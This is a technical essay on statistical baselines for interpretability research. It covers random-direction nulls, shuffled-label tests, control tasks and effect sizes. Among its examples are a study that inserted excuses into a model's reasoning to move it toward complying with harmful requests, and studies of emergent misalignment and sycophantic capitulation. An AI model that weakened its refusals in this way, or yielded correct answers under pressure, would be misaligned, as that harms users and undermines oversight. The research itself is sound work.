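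Reblitz-Richardson describes an experiment that inserted excuses for a harmful request into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and measured how far the activation moved along a refusal direction. Stronger excuses moved it steadily further towards compliance. But about one in five covariance-matched random directions showed as large a movement (p = 0.17 to 0.23), so the shift was not specific to refusal.

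The same work shows how the null can fail. In Qwen2.5-7B, a few coordinates with very large values dominate the covariance, giving a raw effective dimension of 1.0. Random directions drawn from such a covariance are nearly all the same up to sign. The 95th percentile of the cosine between random directions was 0.995 in this model and 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, so even a cosine of 0.9 would have been unremarkable.

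Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation, then recompute the concept directions and the null. This raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has no such dominant coordinate, and the rescaling did not change the verdicts there.

Standardising changes the geometry in which the researcher measures the concept, so it is not a complete solution. Researchers can instead remove each coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance. In one test of whether a refusal direction lies among moral concepts, refusal scored above its controls after standardising (0.20 against 0.10) but below them after the leading directions were projected out (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no adjustment of the null can settle such a disagreement, so researchers need to measure at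 a different token or with a different prompt format.

A positive control can reveal this kind of failure. At the final control token in OLMo, where the effective dimension was 14.7, Reblitz-Richardson tested moral directions against a subspace built from other moral directions. The tested directions should have scored highly, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the null's 95th percentile of 0.557. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not have been evidence for or against a relationship between refusal and morality. The evidence for these failures comes from a single research programme, and each failure was found in only one or two models.

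### Differences between real activations

Researchers can also build random directions from real activations by picking two at random from the same condition, subtracting one from the other and dividing by the length of the result. Before the division, the differences have covariance 2Σ, so they match the spread of the activations. They also keep structure that a normal distribution loses, such as clusters of similar examples. Both activations should come from the same condition because, if pairs are drawn from a balanced pool regardless of condition, about half of the differences will contain Δ or −Δ, which makes the null too strict.

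A single pair difference is noisier than a concept direction averaged over hundreds of examples. Luo and colleagues match the averaging too by giving a random sign to each pair difference that produced their concept direction, then averaging the differences again.

Baselines that match the spread of real activations changed the interpretation of a result about sparse autoencoders. These networks rebuild an activation, with some error, from a few learned features. In early 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee called these errors pathological because replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their rebuilt versions changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations the same distance in an isotropic random direction.

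*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with better baselines. Heimersheim and Jake Mendel had previously used directions that ran from the original activation towards a random one with a realistic mean and covariance. Moving in these directions partly subtracts the original activation, and this subtraction has a large effect of its own. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, either both real or both drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones.

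On about 2 million tokens of web text, both new baselines changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did. At layer 6, the autoencoder errors had nearly the same effect as the baseline of generated activations, so they no longer looked abnormally harmful, although the match varied considerably between layers. The learned features all had more effect than isotropic directions, but whether they had more effect than the new baseline depended on the type of autoencoder and on how many features it used at once.

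Real and generated differences gave almost identical results in that study. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues found a clearer distinction in a follow-up on GPT-2 small, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). They moved activations at layer 1 in small steps towards a target and recorded the step at which the final layer changed most sharply. The average was 41 steps when the target was a real activation and 52 when it was a sample from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. However, their directions again started from the original activation, the design Lee and Heimersheim had criticised.

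In another of their tests, small perturbations changed the final layer less when they started from a real activation than when they started from a generated one. Matching the mean and covariance therefore does not reproduce everything that affects the model's computation. This mainly limits experiments that run the model on altered activations. The gap is linear, so the covariance is enough to determine the approximate standard deviation of its null.

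### Sampling within the leading components

Researchers can also restrict the random directions to the subspace where activations vary most. They combine the first k principal components using independent normal weights and scale the result to unit length. Luo and colleagues use this method with k = 8 alongside isotropic directions. The method keeps the dominant subspace fixed, but it treats the components in that subspace as equally important and ignores everything outside it.

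If Δ_k is the part of Δ inside the subspace, the random gaps have a standard deviation of ‖Δ_k‖/√k. When Δ lies entirely inside the subspace and k is 8, even a direction perfectly aligned with Δ gets a z of only √8, or 2.8. The rank is then more useful than z, because that direction still produces a larger gap than every random one. When Δ lies mostly outside the subspace, the test is too lenient. For example, if k is 8 and only 1% of Δ's squared length falls within the subspace, a direction aligned with Δ gets a z of 28, and one with a cosine of just 0.11 gets a z above 3.

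Important information can lie outside the leading components. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examines a method that projects activations onto the two directions of greatest variance to judge how far a model's languages share representations. At the layers where sharing appears highest, the directions that the projection discards still contain the information about which language a text is in.

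Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, report a wider tendency for concept directions to lie away from high-variance directions. They computed directions for 27 concepts, such as male versus female and country versus capital, in 17 models. They then added up each concept direction's squared length axis by axis, from the highest-variance axis to the lowest. On average, the axes needed to reach half of a concept direction's squared length accounted for 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for random directions.

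Subtracting paired words could cause this pattern by cancelling the high-variance components that the words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with autoencoder features and linear probes, which do not involve subtraction, and again found that concepts favoured the low-variance axes. But random directions also score negative on their summary measure, so some of this tendency is not specific to concepts. The autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.193, while random directions in Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same width, scored −0.207. The main comparison also showed essentially no difference from random directions in the two Llama 3.2 models, and the opposite difference in OLMoE, which activates only some of its parameters for each token.

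This study measured the variance of the unembedding vectors, but how strict a covariance-matched null is depends on the variance of the activations. In the activations studied by Poulis and colleagues, even the weakest truth direction had 0.49% of the total variance, about 20 times as much as an average direction. A concept could therefore lie in low-variance directions of the unembedding vectors and still vary more than average in the activations.

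### Directions for other concepts

The remaining alternative uses directions for unrelated concepts. A researcher applies the same procedure to other labelled data sets, with the same number of examples and the same token position, and scores the resulting directions on the original concept's test data. This tests whether the score is specific to the concept while keeping the estimation method and the real structure of the activations fixed.

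*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts sets of four directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one in four domains, including code and sports. The overlap between domains, measured by squared cosines on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.513, or 657 times the value expected for random subspaces. Directions for writing style, built in the same way, overlap even more, at 0.801, so a large multiple of the random value is not specific to personas.

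The other-concept comparison also helps to interpret smaller overlaps. The directions that the persona sets share across domains have an overlap of 0.182 with the corresponding directions for style and 0.097 with those for topic. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap at about 0.0016, so an isotropic test would find a strong relationship in both cases. Both overlaps look modest compared with the 0.513 overlap between domains, and the paper concludes that the persona structure is distinct but has a stylistic component.

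The same paper uses a related baseline for models fine-tuned separately on bad advice. The activation shifts caused by fine-tuning have a similarity of 0.90 across three such models. Matched random modifications give a similarity of 0.11. This is about eight times the isotropic chance level of 0.014 because the analysis itself introduces some correlation.

If the comparison concepts correlate with the target, as a cautious tone might correlate with formal style, their directions will score well for that reason and the test will be too strict. If the model barely represents them, their directions will be mostly noise and the test will be about as lenient as a covariance-matched one. With only 20 suitable concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

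## Null distributions that repeat the search for a direction

Each random direction is scored once, without any search. A researcher looking for a concept direction fits it to the labels, and often compares several layers, token positions and settings before choosing the best result. The concept direction can therefore score higher than random directions because of the search rather than the concept. Matching the random directions to the activation covariance does not remove this advantage. To remove it, the researcher has to repeat the whole search with uninformative labels.

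### The shuffled-label test

1. Run the analysis with the real labels. Fit a direction on training data, make any choices that depend on its performance, and compute the statistic t on held-out data.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations unchanged.
3. Repeat the entire analysis with the shuffled labels, including the fit and the choices.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled results.
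5. Rank t among them and compute the empirical p-value in the same way as for random directions.

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so the real one should not stand out. Directions fitted to shuffled labels also match the covariance of the activations, so the researcher does not need to estimate Σ.

The test also exposes overfitting. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) studies capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In a pilot with 52 responses from a small Qwen model, a difference-of-means direction had an AUROC of 0.814 on the data used to fit it, and between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. The activations had about 30 times as many coordinates as there were responses, so directions fitted to shuffled labels would have scored highly too. In the full study, the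 AUROC on held-out questions was at most 0.58.

The width of the shuffled null depends on the amount of data. With n held-out examples per condition, shuffling turns the held-out mean difference into pure noise. The gap along a fitted direction then averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of projections along such directions. In the illustrative example with a gap of 2.0, suppose that σ is 2:

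| Held-out examples per condition | Null standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 71 |

The gap is the same in every row. The z-score against isotropic random directions cannot exceed √D, or 32 at this width, but the shuffled-label z-score keeps growing with sample size. Even a tiny gap becomes significant in a large enough sample. The shuffled-label test can therefore establish that activations and labels are related, but researchers need a separate measure of how strongly.

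### What to shuffle and what to refit

A version that needs less compute keeps the fitted direction and shuffles only the test labels. This is valid if the test data played no part in the search, but it ignores how much the direction would change with another training sample. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) ran both versions. It ordered 75 social roles in five levels from micro to macro and built a direction from the contrast between the two end levels. Shuffling the labels with the projections fixed gave strong evidence that the direction orders the roles. The evidence was weaker when each shuffle also rebuilt the contrast, because rebuilding it partly orders the two end levels by construction.

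Researchers can also shuffle only the training labels. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) refitted its classifier to 1,000 such shuffles and scored each version on an unchanged test set. For one test, it also chose the regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights) again for every shuffle. Keeping the strength that worked best for the real labels would have left that part of the search out of the null distribution.

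Refitting need not be expensive. With ridge regression, the predictions on test data are

ŷ = X_test (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ y,

where X and X_test contain the training and test activations, λ sets the penalty and y contains the training labels. Everything before y is independent of the labels, so the researcher computes it once and then needs only one matrix-vector product per permutation. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, estimates that 1,000 permutations over 24 layers and 2,000 texts would take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut. Difference of means has an even simpler one, because Δ is a weighted sum of the activations and shuffling only changes the signs of the weights when the conditions are equal in size.

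### Shuffling within matched groups

Shuffling labels freely breaks every relationship between labels and activations, including those unrelated to the concept. Suppose a model answers a hard question and an easy question five times each, and the user objects every time. The model gives in four times on the hard question and once on the easy one. A direction that tracks only difficulty scores every response to the hard question 1 and every response to the easy one 0. Its AUROC for predicting whether the model gives in is 0.80, with ties counted as half. Free shuffling gives an average AUROC of 0.5, so the direction looks informative.

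If the researcher shuffles labels only among responses to the same question, the hard question always keeps four capitulations and the easy one keeps one. The AUROC is then 0.80 in every permutation, so tracking difficulty does not make the direction's AUROC significant.

The same approach works for other confounds. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen prompts for harmful content, shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses matched pairs of prompts and swaps the two labels in each pair with probability 1/2. It requires at least eight pairs for this test. Because m pairs allow 2^m label assignments, eight pairs give 256, while four would give only 16 and the p-value could not fall below 1/16, or about 0.06.

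### Taking the maximum over layers

As with random directions, the baseline for the best of many layers has to include the search over layers. In the earlier illustration, 30 independent layers had chance AUROCs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of them would exceed the mean plus two standard deviations, or 0.60, about half the time. Keeping the error rate for the best layer at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.65.

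Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent. The maximum-statistic correction accounts for this. In each permutation, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer, refits and scores the direction at each one, and keeps the highest score. The best layer's score with the real labels must exceed the 95th percentile of these maxima. If the layers are nearly identical, the maximum is barely higher than a typical layer's score, so the correction is small.

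This choice affects the baseline for probes that predict whether medical answers are correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes trained on shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, which is close to chance. Their best-layer AUROC averaged about 0.56 over four models and four styles of writing, and the highest was 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels still did better, scoring between 0.71 and 0.77, but the appropriate baseline is well above 0.5.

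The search can cover more than layers. *Unread or Unenforced?* takes the maximum over a grid of 64 combinations in each of 200 permutations, so each condition needs only one test. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* repeats its search for influential attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in each of 99 permutations. Each time, it ranks the heads, shortlists 192, screens 48 of them and builds the final set one head at a time.

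### A validation gate for capitulation

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, combined several of these methods in a follow-up to the pilot above. They tested eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions from a pool of 568, and the user then objected in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or citing an expert. They compared "flips", in which the model switched to a wrong answer, with "holds", in which it kept the correct one.

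For each question that produced both flips and holds, they took the mean difference between the two, then averaged these differences across questions to get a direction. To score the responses to each question, they fitted the direction to the other questions and projected the responses onto it.

Before collecting data, they committed to a gate that required the AUROC to be at least 0.70 and to exceed the mean plus two standard deviations of a null distribution built by shuffling labels within questions. The fixed bar of 0.70 is useful because significance alone depends heavily on sample size. The table gives the best layer's result for each model.

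| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | fail |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | fail |
| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | fail |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | pass |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | pass |
| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | fail |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | fail |
| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | pass |

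The three models with at least 7 billion parameters passed, and the smaller ones failed. Aamir and Bin Adil describe this as a threshold rather than a steady trend, since the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion one. They suggest that the larger model's direction may be less precise because that model flipped less often, which left fewer questions to fit. The direction in Qwen 1.5B was significant against its null but failed the fixed bar, and removing it from the model had no detectable effect on capitulation.

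All models except Qwen 0.5B exceeded their shuffled-label thresholds, which the researchers interpret as a weak signal at every scale. The evidence is thin for Llama 1B. The researchers describe a maximum-statistic correction for attention heads but not for layers, although the table reports the best layer. If the shuffled AUROCs average 0.5, the threshold of 0.559 implies a standard deviation of about 0.03, so Llama 1B is 2.3 standard deviations above chance. The threshold for the best of a few dozen independent layers would be about 3 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the other three models that exceeded their thresholds are between 3.7 and 7.5 standard deviations above chance.

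These standard deviations come from only 20 permutations, so each has a relative error of about 16%. Processing the questions in a different order could also move thresholds by up to 0.02, which is more than the 0.01 by which Llama 1B cleared its threshold.

As a positive control, they used the same code to find a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one. The AUROC was 1.000 in all eight models, and they conclude that the searches failed elsewhere because there was no usable direction to find. However, an objection adds a user message to the prompt, which is much easier to detect than a tendency to give in. The control rules out a broken pipeline, but it does not show that the method could find a subtle direction.

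Matching by question also left a confound in the data. Each question appeared only once with each type of objection, so a flip and a hold on the same question always came from different types. If one type causes more flips, a direction that tracks the wording of that type can score well. Shuffling within questions breaks the link between type and outcome, so the null distribution does not account for this confound.

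The attention heads in the first layer show that the problem occurs in practice. These heads have barely processed the text, so they should carry little information about whether the model will give in. Yet in Qwen 7B, 57% of them exceeded their own shuffled-label thresholds, compared with 25% of the heads in the middle third of the model.

As a check, the researchers computed a separate direction for each type of objection. All 46 cosines between these directions were positive, although in Qwen 7B they were as low as 0.10. This suggests that the original direction does not mainly detect wording. But the new directions did not control for the question, and the same questions appear under every type, so shared question content could produce some of the agreement.

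### Why mean plus two standard deviations failed

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for capitulation in individual attention heads. The largest model has 1,920 heads. They ran 200 permutations and used the 95th percentile of the maximum over all heads as an additional threshold.

| Model | Heads | Best AUROC | Maximum-based threshold | Heads above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0 |
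| Qwen 1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0 |
| Qwen 3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Qwen 7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 12 |
| Qwen 14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 4 |
| Llama 1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 6 |

The best head had a higher AUROC than the best layer in seven of the eight models, but a search that large produces high scores even from noise. In Qwen 0.5B, for example, an AUROC of 0.742 did not exceed the threshold from shuffled labels.

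The gate still applied an older condition that each head's score exceed the mean plus two standard deviations of its own shuffled scores. The best head in Qwen 7B scored 0.840, above the maximum-based threshold of 0.821 but below its own threshold of 0.924, so the model failed. A single head's shuffled score can never exceed the maximum over all heads in the same permutation, so a threshold for one head should be lower than one that covers all 784. However, the per-head threshold was higher for 150 heads.

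The researchers explain that the shuffled scores were heavy-tailed, so the mean and standard deviation described them poorly. The standard deviation also depends on scores far below the mean, which don't affect how often noise produces a high score. If a head's AUROC is 0.29 in half of the permutations and 0.71 in the other half, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.21. The threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, is then 0.92, even though no permutation scored above 0.71.

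Leaving out one question at a time may contribute to such low scores. When the shuffled differences nearly cancel, the average of the remaining differences points away from the one left out, so many questions score badly.

A percentile of the shuffled scores avoids the problem, and Aamir and Bin Adil recommend dropping the older condition when there are hundreds of positions to search. They kept it in their main analysis because they had committed to it in advance. With it, only Qwen 3B had heads that passed, by a margin of 0.006. Its three passing heads were scattered across layers 2, 29 and 35. They interpret this as noise, which is plausible because, with a 5% error rate and eight independent models, the chance of at least one false pass is 34%. Under the maximum-based threshold alone, Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B also pass.

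### When standardising favours shuffled labels

Repeating the search is not enough if shuffling the labels changes what the statistic measures. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) looked for features that are more active when Qwen3-1.7B gives philosophical answers to open-ended questions than when it writes recipes or repair instructions. For each of the about 32,000 features in their sparse autoencoder, they computed the difference in average activation between the two sets of texts.

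They ranked the features by standardised difference, subtracting the mean difference across all features from each feature's difference and dividing by the standard deviation of the differences. In a permutation test, this kind of score was larger with shuffled labels than with the real ones.

The cause is the denominator, which is the standard deviation over features. With the real labels, many features differ between the two sets, so the standard deviation is large. With shuffled labels, almost every difference is close to zero, and the small standard deviation that remains comes mainly from the autoencoder's reconstruction noise. Dividing the largest noise difference by this small number gives a very large result.

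Suppose the largest difference is 30 and the standard deviation over features is 1 with real labels, and that these values are 1.5 and 0.03 with shuffled labels. The standardised values are then 30 and 50. A permutation test with this statistic would still keep its nominal false-positive rate, but it would miss a real effect because the effect also increases the standard deviation that the difference is divided by.

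Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore used the largest raw difference. It was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 over 200 permutations, none of which reached 31.55.

Their test still shuffles texts freely, although the texts come from only 40 prompts with up to 100 answers each. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, and free shuffling splits them between the two groups, which makes the null too narrow. Any difference in topic between the two groups of prompts would also count as an effect. Reassigning whole prompts would be stricter, because it would treat the data as 40 prompts rather than thousands of separate texts.

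### Controls that test other hypotheses

Researchers also randomise the examples that define the concept, the task or the network. Each control rules out a different explanation of a high score:

| Control | What the researcher randomises | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Which example has which label | The search finds equally good directions for meaningless labels |
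| Random example sets | The examples that define the concept | Vectors from arbitrary examples affect the output as much |
| Control task | The label assigned to each word | The probe can learn arbitrary labels just as well |
| Randomised weights | The network's parameters | An untrained network would score as highly |

#### Concept vectors from random examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV, a method for testing whether a concept influences an image classifier. To get a concept vector for stripes, they train a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and use its weights as the vector. The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra images for which a small step along this vector raises the model's score for "zebra".

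A random set of images also produces a vector, so TCAV typically involves training 500 vectors, each separating the striped images from a different random set. A t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that also trains vectors to separate pairs of random sets and compares the two average scores. Both versions test the effect on the model's output rather than how well the concept separates activations.

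Testing an average makes the result depend on the number of runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of 0.009, so even an average score of 0.52 is significant. Dividing by the standard error of the random mean in the random-direction z-score causes the same problem.

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured how often such tests find effects that probably do not exist, such as an influence of texture concepts on the class "great white shark". With TCAV's sensitivity measure, the t-test found an effect in 100% of cases, the test against random unit vectors in 80%, and the test against shuffled labels in 60%. With their own measure, which takes a step along the vector and records the change in the output, the rates were 93%, 40% and 13%. Some of these effects may be real, since the classifier might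 use texture to recognise sharks. But the comparison shows that random directions can be a much weaker control than directions fitted to shuffled labels.

#### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task that the model does not represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this capacity in probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

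A linear probe had 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer had almost the same accuracy on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. If the researchers had shuffled tags separately for every occurrence of a word, neither probe could have done better than chance on new text, and the control task would not have distinguished them.

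*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe's capacity. Its method, which prompts the language model to extract the property, reached 74.48% on a similar control task. This made it the least selective method by this measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that representations can contain information that helps with the control task. Random word tags are easier to learn when the representation identifies the current word, so low selectivity may partly reflect the representation.

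Researchers can tailor a control task to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning recover the correct answer when inserted into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which measures how much a probe can learn from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

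#### Networks with randomised weights

A probe can also succeed because the input text already contains the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this by running the same analysis on networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain regions that appeared to respond to emotion.

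The main experiments compare each trained model with 100 randomised versions. For BERT, an early language model, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the average activation of 1,000 sentences. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised networks. BERT may still represent sentiment. Randomised networks can also do well on this task because they give different words different vectors, and words such as "awful" are enough to predict many labels.

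In the test for parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised networks. According to the paper, the other layers contain information about parts of speech, but it is largely available from the token embeddings, the vectors the network starts with.

Another experiment kept the embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomised only the layers after them. Probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did better than those on the randomised layers, with a z of about 25. Since the embeddings were the same, this difference measures what the trained layers add to them.

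One objection is that beating a randomised network is a weak test. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a probe may beat the random version without having identified the concept that its researcher claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this, but notes that randomising all the weights is only one of many possible nulls. A researcher can instead reinitialise one block, use a partly trained model or shuffle the labels, depending on which alternative explanation they want to rule out.

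Some of these nulls are unsuitable for particular methods. For example, the paper lists random rotations of the activations, but a difference-of-means direction rotates with the activations, so every projection stays the same and the null always equals the real result.

More broadly, the paper recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and check whether other explanations fit equally well. In one of its examples, two components each copy the input, and the system outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either component reproduces the system's behaviour when the other is switched off, so explanations based on either one fit equally well. A better null distribution cannot distinguish between them, so the researcher has to set each component separately and observe the output.

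## Cohen's d and how it differs from the z-score

None of these null distributions measures how well a direction separates individual examples. Cohen's d does, by dividing the gap by the standard deviation of projections within a condition:

d = (w · Δ) / √(wᵀΣw).

### Computing d

To estimate d, a researcher projects every example onto w and computes the variance of the projections in each condition, s₊² and s₋². With n₊ and n₋ examples, the pooled standard deviation is

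s = √[((n₊ − 1)s₊² + (n₋ − 1)s₋²) / (n₊ + n₋ − 2)].

When the conditions are equal in size, this is the square root of the average of the two variances. In the illustrative example with width 1,024, a Δ of length 2.5 and a gap of 2.0, suppose that projections have a standard deviation of 1.0 in both conditions. Then d is 2.0. (The shuffled-label table assumed a standard deviation of 2, for which d would be 1.0.)

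Small samples overstate d on average, and *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer on effect sizes, recommends Hedges' correction for this. The bias comes from the denominator. A standard deviation that happens to be too small raises d by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The usual approximation multiplies d by

1 − 3/(4(n₊ + n₋) − 9).

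Hedges' correction for small samples reduces a d of 2.0 to 1.81 when there are five examples per condition. The reduction is 2% with 20 examples per condition and 0.4% with 100. The correction assumes that the researcher fixed the direction in advance, so it does not adjust for overfitting.

The estimate of d still has random error. With n examples per condition, its standard error is about √(2/n + d²/(4n)). For d = 2.0 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 2.3.

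### From d to AUROC

If projections are normal with the same standard deviation σ in both conditions, d determines the AUROC. Take one random example from each condition and subtract the lower condition's projection from the higher one's. The result is normal, with a mean equal to the gap and a variance of 2σ². The probability that it is positive is therefore

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 2.0 this is 0.92. The best threshold on the projection, halfway between the two means, classifies a share Φ(d/2) of the examples correctly.

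| d | AUROC | Accuracy at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 4.0 | 0.998 | 98% |

Jacob Cohen called values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 small, medium and large, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that he considered these thresholds arbitrary. They suit probes badly because a "large" d of 0.8 corresponds to a classifier that gets about a third of its cases wrong.

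The conversion from d to AUROC fails when a few activations have extreme projections. Suppose that 1% of the examples in each condition lie 20 units above or below their mean and the rest have a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is then about 2.2, so a gap of 2.0 between the means gives a d of only 0.9. That d would imply an AUROC of 0.74, but the actual AUROC is 0.91 because few of the pairs it compares include an outlier. Reporting both d and AUROC makes such cases visible.

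### Three denominators

Cohen's d, the t-statistic and the random-direction z-score can all have the same gap in the numerator, but their denominators differ. The table continues the illustrative example.

| Statistic | Denominator | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d | Standard deviation among examples, 1.0 | 2.0 | How well does the direction separate individual examples? |
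| t, 100 examples per condition | Standard error of the gap, 0.14 | 14 | Could the gap be zero in the wider population of texts? |
| t, 10,000 examples per condition | Standard error of the gap, 0.014 | 141 | The same |
| Random-direction z | Standard deviation among directions, 0.078 | 25.6 | Is the gap larger than the gaps along arbitrary directions? |

With n examples per condition, the standard error of the gap is σ√(2/n), so t = d√(n/2). As n increases, t grows without limit, like the shuffled-label z-score, while d converges to its true value. At n = 10,000, a d of 0.05 gives a t of 3.5 and an AUROC of 0.51. The gap is almost certainly real, but the direction is barely better than chance at telling a text in one condition from a text in the other.

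The isotropic z is √D times the cosine between w and Δ, so it contains the length of Δ but not the spread of the examples. Cohen's d contains the spread but not the length of Δ. Each can therefore change while the other stays the same:

| Length of Δ | Gap | Within-condition standard deviation | z | d | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 25.6 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 10 | 25.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
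| 64 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.998 |

In the second row, the direction lies close to the mean difference, but the examples vary so much along it that the conditions overlap almost completely. In the last row, the conditions also differ much more in something unrelated, such as prompt length. That difference gives a typical random direction a gap of 2.0 as well, so the concept direction looks ordinary even though it separates the conditions almost perfectly.

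A researcher can avoid the second kind of error by using d as the statistic and computing it for every random direction. If projections on random directions have a standard deviation of about 4, their gaps of about 2.0 correspond to d values of about 0.5. The concept direction's d of 4.0 is then eight standard deviations of the null distribution from zero. This version tests whether the direction separates examples unusually well, which is often what the researcher wanted to know.

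### A z of 9.8 for a change of 0.002

In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a very large z for a very small effect. They built a valence direction for Qwen3-4B using the method from Radwan's image study, but replaced the images with paraphrases of nine short stories, one per emotion.

They then trained a logistic regression probe on the model's full activations to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probe's AUROC was 0.909. It fell to 0.907 when they removed the valence direction from the activations and retrained the probe. This drop had a z of 9.8 relative to the drops from removing each of 20 random directions.

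The z-score is large because removing a random direction changes almost nothing. The paper does not give the mean or standard deviation of the random results. If their mean was zero, a drop of 0.002 and a z-score of 9.8 imply a standard deviation of about 0.0002. From rounding alone, the actual drop could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.003. Twenty random directions are also too few to estimate the z-score precisely.

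The AUROC drop of 0.002 measures how much sentiment information is available only along the valence direction, so it does not show that the direction separates positive from negative reviews poorly. Because the researchers retrained the probe after removing the direction, it could recover sentiment from any other direction that carries the same information. If two coordinates held identical sentiment scores, removing either one and retraining would leave the AUROC unchanged, however large d was along each.

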